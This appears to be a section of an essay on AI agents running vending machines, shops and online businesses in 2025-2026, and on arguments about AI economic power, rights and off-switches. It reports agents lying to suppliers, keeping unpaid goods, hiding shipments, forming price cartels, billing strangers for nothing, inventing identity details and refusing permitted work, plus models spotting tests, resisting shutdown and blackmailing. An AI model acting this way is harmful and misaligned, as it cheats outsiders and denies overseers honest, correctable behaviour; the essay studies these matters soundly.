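Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, where it can repeat the same task with each one. A model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine in San Francisco. It has to find suppliers, bargain with them by email, set prices and keep the machine stocked. It must pay a daily fee of $2, and the run ends early if it misses more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers cheat or go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several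 runs.

In late September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the Vending-Bench 2 benchmark with $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* quotes an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, about four times Astra's result.

The newest models do not always score highest. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked twelfth. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), it recognised the test and recalled details from the published paper about it. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were exam questions. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. A low score may therefore partly reflect how a model behaves when it thinks it is being tested.

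Some high-scoring models earned part of their money by lying. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and asked its supplier for a price of $1.00, which the supplier refused. It then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for, and Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. When competing against other machines, Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time.

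Andon Labs could catch these lies because it had the models' reasoning, notes and emails. It counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in the text it was working from, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up. Anna could never have examined Boris this way. An owner who reads an AI manager's logs can know much more about it than a Roman master knew about his slave.

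### Shops with human staff

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an AI manager called Luna, which uses Claude models. According to *World's first AI store manager*, a podcast page, Luna had a budget of $100,000, signed the lease and hired staff. Software cannot be a tenant or an employer, so some person or company, presumably Andon Labs, must have taken on those obligations. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that Andon Labs itself signed the lease for a café in Stockholm, then gave an agent called Mona a budget and full authority over operations.

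That August, newspapers reported that Luna had fired an employee who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended the dismissal, but humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). Luna's authority was like that of a supervisor who can recommend a dismissal but needs the employer to carry it out. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written a policy on lateness, forgotten it, and needed a reminder. Luna gave the employee repeated warnings before recommending dismissal.

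Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no purpose in the shop except to advertise Andon Labs. According to an SFGate report relayed in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the shop was short of customers and losing money fast by September. The Stockholm café did better, but PYMNTS's account covers only its first two weeks, when customers might have come just out of curiosity.

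### Agents with bank accounts

Other experiments in 2026 let agents spend money without asking first. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes a 24-hour trial in which an agent called Saul took over a simple iPhone app. Saul had $250 in a current account and a virtual Visa card with $100 on it. It gained five users, brought in no new revenue and ended with $250.50. Bottleneck Labs puts the loss at $447, which presumably includes the cost of running the model.

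The company then gave each of seven models $300, an unlocked computer, an email address and an account with the payment company Stripe, and told them to make as much money as they could. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that after 72 hours they had sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing except $5 that one agent paid itself. They had spent about $360 of the money, and running them had cost about another $2,800. Most of the agents chose to sleep for much of the time, one for over 40 hours straight.

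An agent called Quinn, which ran on the Chinese model Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails offering to audit people's software that its providers blocked it. It then realised that Stripe emails invoices to customers itself, and used Stripe to send 50 invoices for between $49 and $599, a total of $12,350, to people who had ordered nothing. In its reasoning, Quinn considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that it was a legitimate sales technique. Another agent, running on Grok 4.5, sent invoices for $81 the same way.

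Bottleneck Labs had software recording every message and every step of the agents' reasoning, but the record did not help recipients until somebody acted on it. By its own account, the company stopped Quinn once it saw recipients complaining about spam, then voided all the invoices.

The largest of these trials ended in December 2026. Andon Labs had Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon run five businesses each, with $1,000 per business, and let the models choose what to sell. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had an American bank account, a debit card and a Stripe account. The businesses could not approach strangers uninvited, as Quinn had done, and they had to deliver within 24 hours and offer easy refunds.

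Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists a loss for each of the fifteen. Together they made twelve sales worth about $826 and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models.

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $311 |

Astra came first because it did very little. It turned away a Santa Claus actor who could have worked within the time limit. Fable, which had come twelfth in the simulation a few weeks earlier, made nearly all the sales, mainly of permit reports for builders and programmes for funerals, but it lost more than Astra because it spent heavily on advertising. Five businesses over three days are too few to rank the models, but caution plainly counted for more in this ranking than the ability to sell.

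The three models also differed in how readily they would make commitments on a business's behalf. Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service for a business, and it asked for human help 21 times although the rules did not allow it. Neon did more by itself, including jobs that the other models passed to a human. But it promised customers things it did not yet have, and it twice invented a date of birth to complete a sign-up form. Fable refused to invent one, calling it "a false statement about identity". Even with a bank account and a card, the agents kept running into forms designed for humans to fill in.

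### How owners limit what an agent can spend

Banks and payment companies have begun to design accounts that AI agents can use. In September 2026, Ant International, a payments company based in Singapore, introduced a business account from which AI agents can move money within permissions set in advance. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) reports the launch, but its title overstates the news, because the account is for a business that may let an agent use it. The same month, the American regulator of national banks conditionally approved three new trust banks, Agora, Catena and Bastion. PYMNTS's *OCC Opens Three Bank Doors to Stablecoins and AI Agents* (2026) connects the approvals with payments by AI agents.

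Owners have therefore limited their agents in several ways. Ayrey decided whether to grant each of Truth Terminal's requests, and Anthropic required Claudius to ask a person to make purchases. Bottleneck Labs and Andon Labs let their agents spend freely up to their account balance. A prepaid balance resembles a peculium, but it does not cap what creditors can claim from the owner.

Claudius and Seymour Cash, two AI agents running a shop, nearly made a contract that could have left the shop owing more than it had. An Anthropic engineer asked for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour suggested 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, with the engineer buying the onions himself and the two sides settling any difference from the actual price in cash. If onions had risen to $1.15 a pound, the shop would have owed him 50 cents a pound, or $200. The agents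 were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 law bans trading in onion futures. If the contract had been lawful, a rule like the one in UNCITRAL's model law would have bound the company using the agents.

A balance also doesn't limit how much an agent demands from other people. Quinn had $300 to spend and billed strangers for 41 times that amount. If any of them had paid by mistake, the money would have gone into an account belonging to Bottleneck Labs, which would have had to repay it.

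### Who held what

The legal position was simple in most of these cases because the company running the experiment supplied the money and opened the accounts. Ayrey said he managed Truth Terminal's wallet, and Andon Labs signed the café's lease. In the other rows, legal ownership is inferred from who provided the money.

| Case | Title | Control | Benefit | Power to bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | Ayrey, with a foundation to follow | Ayrey, after discussion with the bot | Unclear: legally Ayrey, though he said the money was for the bot | Ayrey, through the wallet |
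| Project Vend | Anthropic or Andon Labs, unclear which | Claudius for stock and prices, a person for purchases | The same companies | Claudius for sales to customers |
| Andon Market | Presumably Andon Labs | Luna, with human review of the dismissal | Andon Labs, which bears the losses | Luna in daily trade, a human or company for the lease |
| Stockholm café | Andon Labs | Mona | Andon Labs | Mona within its budget, Andon Labs for the lease |
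| Bottleneck Labs' trials | Bottleneck Labs | The agents, until staff stopped them | Bottleneck Labs | The agents, by card and online |
| Fifteen businesses | Andon Labs or companies it set up | The agents | Andon Labs | The agents, by card, sale and online terms |

The agents in the last two trials could spend without approval, unlike Claudius, but they were worse at making money than the later Claudius, which has had the best results so far in a real shop. So far, agents with more independence have not shown more business skill.

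None of these systems kept money against its owner's wishes, but most had no gains to keep, and the people in charge were running experiments they expected to end. Ayrey is the exception, because he controlled a large sum and was trying to give up his own access to it.

When agents did take something that was not theirs, they took it from outsiders. The goods GPT-6 Sol did not pay for and the false prices Opus 5.5 quoted added to the balance of the simulated company that employed them. Quinn got around a limit imposed by email providers while following Bottleneck Labs' instruction to make as much money as possible.

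## Could AI gather economic power without rights? The arguments

The AI shopkeepers and traders of 2025 and 2026 mostly lost money, so their owners gave up little by stopping them. Stopping one would be harder if it made a steady profit and nobody else in the firm knew how to run the business. Some writers on AI and law expect such software to end up with great economic power while owning nothing, while others see its lack of rights as a serious obstacle. They also disagree about whether giving AI systems legal rights would make this outcome safer or bring it about sooner.

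### Control without ownership

People could lose control of a business to software without the software breaking any rules. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humans might gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through ordinary decisions to hand work to AI. A firm that lets software choose its suppliers and investments can act faster than a rival whose managers check every choice. If the software also chooses better, the rival has to hand over those choices too or lose customers. Copying an AI system takes only computing power, while training a manager takes years, so investors favour firms that rely on software. People also have less reason to learn a job that software may soon do, which leaves fewer people able to take the work back.

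Kulveit and colleagues think economies have served people fairly well partly because they needed people. Pay for labour has stayed near 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. Workers spend their wages, and firms compete for that money. If AI systems did most of the work, wages would shrink, and so would consumers' influence over what firms make. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live well on dividends or state benefits while a growing share of the economy serves purposes they did not choose. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy and other necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them.

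All of this could happen without any change in legal ownership. Human shareholders could own every company, as Anna owns the bakery, and still be unable to follow what their companies were doing. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that close supervision would help, because the work would be too fast, large and complex for people to check.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress. A chip shortage or a long recession might give people time to notice what was happening. But firms would presumably face the same pressure once progress resumed, so this objection is mainly about timing.

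The argument has a bigger gap on the question of wealth. It concerns humanity's overall influence, and doesn't show that any particular AI system would accumulate money or use it for its own aims. Software might do what each owner wants even as owners collectively lose control of the economy.

So far, there is little evidence for handing over whole businesses to AI. In Anthropic's shop, Claude did best under tight rules, with a person approving each purchase. The banks' share-trading software is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues describe.

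### What an owner can take back

The argument that rights matter starts from how weak an AI system's position is under current law. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues for changing the law, but it also describes that position well. Anyone who promises to pay an AI system can break the promise without penalty, because the system cannot enforce a contract. If the other side does pay, the system's owner can take the money. The owner can also forbid any deal that doesn't benefit him, or promise the system a share of the profits, go back on his word, and threaten to delete it if it disobeys.

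A human nominee could keep any money an AI system put in his name. A Russian lord who held his serfs' fields in his own name had to consider his reputation with the other serfs, but a nominee who cheats one AI system loses little unless other systems find out.

These legal powers are less useful to an owner who cannot afford to exercise them or doesn't know he should. Salib and Goldstein themselves point out that a reasonably capable system without rights could gain resources by persuading people to help it, making promises, and copying itself across the internet. Both sides can therefore agree about the law, but they differ over how often owners would use it. A simple calculation shows how much that frequency matters.

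### A fund of 1 million

An AI system manages a fund of 1 million for its owner. The fund earns 15 per cent a year, and the owner withdraws 5 per cent, so it grows by 10 per cent. After ten years the owner has taken out about 800,000, and the AI controls 2.59 million, all of which still belongs to the owner.

If there is also a 10 per cent chance each year that the owner recalls the fund, perhaps because he needs cash or finds a better manager, the chance that the fund lasts ten years is 0.9 to the power of ten, or 35 per cent. The expected sum under the AI's control is then 35 per cent of 2.59 million, or 0.90 million, which is less than it started with. The expected sum shrinks whenever the chance of recall is above about 9 per cent a year.

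| Chance of recall each year | Chance the fund lasts ten years | Expected sum under the AI's control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.59 million |
| 1% | 90% | 2.35 million |
| 5% | 60% | 1.55 million |
| 10% | 35% | 0.90 million |
| 20% | 11% | 0.28 million |

Individual funds would fare very differently from these averages. Suppose a thousand owners set up such funds, and each independently had a 10 per cent chance of recalling theirs each year. After ten years about 650 funds would be gone, and the other 350 would hold 2.59 million each. Someone who saw only the surviving funds might conclude that a lack of rights had done the systems no harm. Roman inscriptions can mislead in the same way, because they mostly record slaves who prospered.

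The chance of recall would probably change over ten years. If the owner could earn only 5 per cent elsewhere, recalling the fund would cost him 100,000 in the first year and about 259,000 a year by the end of the tenth. Suppose this makes him more reluctant, and the chance falls by one percentage point a year, from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. The fund then has a 57 per cent chance of lasting ten years, and the expected sum is 1.47 million. If the chance of recall stays at 1 per cent for another ten years, the expected sum reaches 3.44 million, compared with 0.82 million if the chance had stayed at 10 per cent throughout.

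It could also rise, since a larger fund is more tempting to heirs and creditors. Ottoman sultans had more to gain from confiscating a rich official's estate than a poor one's.

Whether AI systems could build up wealth without rights therefore depends mostly on whether owners can still take back control in practice. An owner who keeps a second manager trained, or moves the fund to a rival system for a month every year, can still replace the AI in year ten. If he has instead dismissed everyone who understood the fund, he still has the legal right to replace the AI, but using it could ruin him.

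### Giving AI something to lose

Salib and Goldstein propose taking the power of recall away from owners. Their argument concerns future AI systems that can carry out long plans, match people at most work, and have goals somewhat different from their owners'. An owner whose system shares 40 per cent of his goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. The system can foresee this and has a reason to resist, which in turn gives the owner, who can foresee the resistance, a reason to act first.

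They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. If neither humans nor AI systems attack, each side gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000.

Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening to punish AI systems wouldn't deter them, because a system that already expects its owner to switch it off has nothing to lose. They think a right not to be switched off wouldn't do much either, because it would benefit AI systems only at humans' expense. The systems would therefore doubt that humans would keep honouring it. Salib and Goldstein instead propose rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damage, because trade benefits both sides. In their model, each enforceable trade is worth 3 to each side. After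 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than it could get from a successful attack, and can go on trading.

The model leaves out discounting, though people, and perhaps AI systems, value later gains less than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed, but sometimes no number of trades is enough. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, weekly trades worth 3 each have a total present value of about 3,200, however long they continue. To be worth more than 5,000, the trades would have to happen more than 80 times a year. Salib and Goldstein stress that their numbers are only illustrative, and real trade could be far more frequent. But their argument requires AI systems to care a good deal about the distant future.

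Trade also requires humans to have something to sell, and Salib and Goldstein argue that they may, even if AI systems become better at everything. If a system earns $100 from an hour of computing spent on research, it gains by paying a person $30 for bookkeeping that would take the system an hour. Once an extra hour of computing costs less than $30, the system would do better to buy that hour than to hire the person. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument also fails if AI systems run short of something humans need to live, such as energy.

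The claim about having something to lose is easier to defend. A system that could steal 500,000 worth of computing power with a 40 per cent chance of getting caught would gain 300,000 on average if it owned nothing. If it owned 2 million and would forfeit everything when caught, it would lose 500,000 on average. But if the chance of getting caught were only 10 per cent, it would gain 250,000 on average despite the risk to its property. Property therefore makes it easier to deter crimes that people can detect, but a system with aims of its own would still have a reason to look for crimes it could hide, including some that would be disastrous for humans and harmless to software.

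Salib and Goldstein also exaggerate how little a system without rights has to lose. A system that has run a fund for years can lose control of it. Roman masters kept slaves honest partly by letting them manage property that the masters still owned and could take back. This is a weaker incentive than ownership, because the owner may also take the fund away from an honest manager.

Another of their examples suggests how much humans might have to give up for peace. Suppose a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each could expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer any split that gave each of them more than that. But if the AI side had a 90 per cent chance of winning, it could expect 72 per cent from fighting and humans only 8 per cent. Humans would then be better off accepting 9 per cent than going to war, though peace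 on those terms would look a lot like extortion.

### Giving up the switch

Several well-known figures oppose rights for AI, including the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. According to *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026), they worry that rights would outlaw the off-switch humans might need if a system became dangerous. Harari and Tegmark spoke on a panel at Davos in January 2026, and the title of one account of it calls granting robots rights and then building superintelligence "the dumbest thing we've ever done in human history".

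The fund shows why rights might also speed up the growth of AI wealth. If the AI owned the 1 million, no separate owner could recall it or withdraw 5 per cent a year. With growth of 15 per cent and a 1 per cent chance each year that a court seized the fund, the expected sum after ten years would be 3.66 million, about four times the 0.90 million in the original example. The AI could also spend some of the money on lawyers to make seizure less likely.

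*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further, proposing that AI systems have inalienable ownership of their weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and of the computing resources they need to exist. That would presumably make it hard even for a court to take away a system's means of earning money.

Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could sometimes make things worse. A moderately powerful system might trade peacefully for years and use its profits to grow, until it no longer needed humans or feared them. They would therefore attach duties to the rights. AI systems could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve their own abilities without human oversight. Penalties would depend on how much a violation had helped the system become ungovernable, rather than on the harm done so far.

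They also doubt that early rights would be impossible to withdraw, since people would probably unite against AI systems after a failed attack. That is plausible if the attack is dramatic, but it is much less reassuring about gradual disempowerment, which may never involve a single event for people to unite against.

Alexander and Simon defend rights in another way, by distinguishing an off-switch from a kill-switch. An off-switch suspends a system and saves its weights and current state so it can be restarted. Governments already quarantine people, commit them to hospital and detain them before trial, subject to legal safeguards. Alexander and Simon argue that American law could allow the suspension of a dangerous AI system on similar terms, even if it had a right to continued existence. A kill-switch, which permanently deletes the system, would be much harder to justify. They don't propose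 such rights for today's systems, and they note that a state can already dissolve a company, so the problem doesn't arise for AI systems with only corporate status.

This is a good answer to the fear that rights would leave humans helpless in an emergency, but it doesn't address wealth. An owner can recall a fund for any reason, such as disappointing returns or a wish to spend the money. Under Alexander and Simon's scheme, a government would need evidence that the system was dangerous, and a system that grew very rich through lawful trade might never produce any.

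Arbel and colleagues, who include Salib and Goldstein, respond to the worry that AI-run companies would hasten disempowerment. They argue that if AI does most of the work, somebody will receive the returns, and without AI-run companies those returns could go to the few companies that develop the technology. A government could tax AI-run companies and share out the money. In the example, a tax of a third of the fund's annual return would slow its growth from 15 to 10 per cent, just as the owner's withdrawals did.

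But Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt that governments would keep sharing. States have needed citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in armies. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Arbel and colleagues' A-corps would at least have human owners, though those owners could become as dependent on the software as the owner of the fund.

Refusing rights doesn't solve that problem either. Chesterman suggests that the law could let software act for people in limited fields, such as trading and logistics, but never in its own name. This would let humans keep the legal power to recall the software, as would the American state laws against AI personhood, but that power would not help an owner who could no longer manage without the software.

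### Where software differs from a slave or a serf

History shows that people without rights could run large businesses, but AI systems differ from them in ways that could change the outcome.

Copying helps both the software and its owner. Boris was hard to dismiss because only he knew which customers paid late, but an owner who has an AI manager's files and notes can start another copy with the same knowledge. Anthropic's shop did better after newer models took over, which is the best evidence so far that an owner can replace an AI manager without losing the business. However, the shop was small, and Anthropic had made all three models. A firm that rents its software may have no files to copy, so it depends on the developer as well as on the software.

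But a successful AI system can copy itself to run a thousand funds as easily as one, and copying also makes it hard to punish. Arbel and colleagues imagine a householder who asks an AI agent to improve his internet connection. The agent launches seventeen copies of itself and calls in other companies' agents, and they end up using a defence contractor's network. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist, and punishing an unrelated agent would not deter the one responsible. Arbel and colleagues designed the A-corp to give courts a lasting entity to hold responsible. *Against Coercion* would give rights to individual systems but leaves open how to tell them apart once they can copy themselves.

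AI systems also have no fixed lifespan. A slave had only one lifetime to build up his fund, but an AI's fund could keep growing. If never recalled, a fund of 1 million growing at 10 per cent a year would reach 117 million in fifty years. With a 10 per cent chance of recall each year, it would have about one chance in 200 of lasting that long. A long life therefore matters mainly when recall is rare or when nobody is left to order it, as when an agent outlives its owner. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could seize such an agent's operating capital or "arrest" its software, as courts arrest ships.

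Developers replace their models quickly, and a new model may not share the old one's aims. None of the business trials of 2025 and 2026 kept one unchanged model in charge of a real shop for a year, so they provide little evidence of what a model would do if it ran a business for decades.

Software may have neither a slave's fear of punishment nor his hope of freedom. Arbel and colleagues reply that deterrence doesn't depend on feelings. If a system needs money and computing power to reach a goal, taking them away gives it a reason to behave differently. They cite a 2025 experiment by Anthropic in which AI models, under certain conditions, attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. Alexander and Simon cite another experiment from that year, in which unfinished tasks led some leading models to resist shutdown. These experiments show that models can act to keep themselves running. They don't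 show that the models are afraid, or how often models would act this way in ordinary business.

AI agents don't wish for freedom, which probably slows their accumulation of wealth, because that wish was one of a slave's strongest reasons to save. The AI agents that cheated in the trials were adding to their owners' balances, not their own savings.

Copies of one AI model can start with the same goals, which makes it easier for them to coordinate than it was for the Mamluks who overthrew their sultan's heir after years of training together. The copies could warn each other about dishonest nominees, or all refuse to work for an owner who had recalled a fund. Owners would also find it harder to use one system to watch another, as Anthropic found with Claudius and Seymour Cash. The calculation for a thousand funds assumed independent decisions, but a fault shared by every copy could affect all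 the funds at once.

Arbel and colleagues expect AI-run companies that profit from the legal order to help stop any that go rogue. This is more likely if the companies use different models. The model version also matters, since Claude Opus 5 took part in price cartels in Andon Labs' simulation but Opus 5.5 refused to.

The difference that most favours owners is that they can inspect, retrain and switch off software, whereas no sultan could read a soldier's thoughts or rewrite his loyalties. A developer who dislikes what it finds in a model's reasoning, much of which it can read, can train the model to behave differently.

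Inspection is less useful when a model detects that it is being watched. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the vending simulation as a test, and Salib and Goldstein cite research suggesting that models may hide their real goals during safety evaluations. Somebody also has to act on the records. In Quinn's case, Bottleneck Labs did so only after strangers had complained.

Chesterman thinks the off switch is reassuring only while machines remain fallible, since a far more intelligent system might predict and block any attempt to use it. Long before then, owners may hesitate to use it for ordinary business reasons. The fund's owner can switch off its manager at any moment, but would immediately need someone else able to look after 2.59 million.
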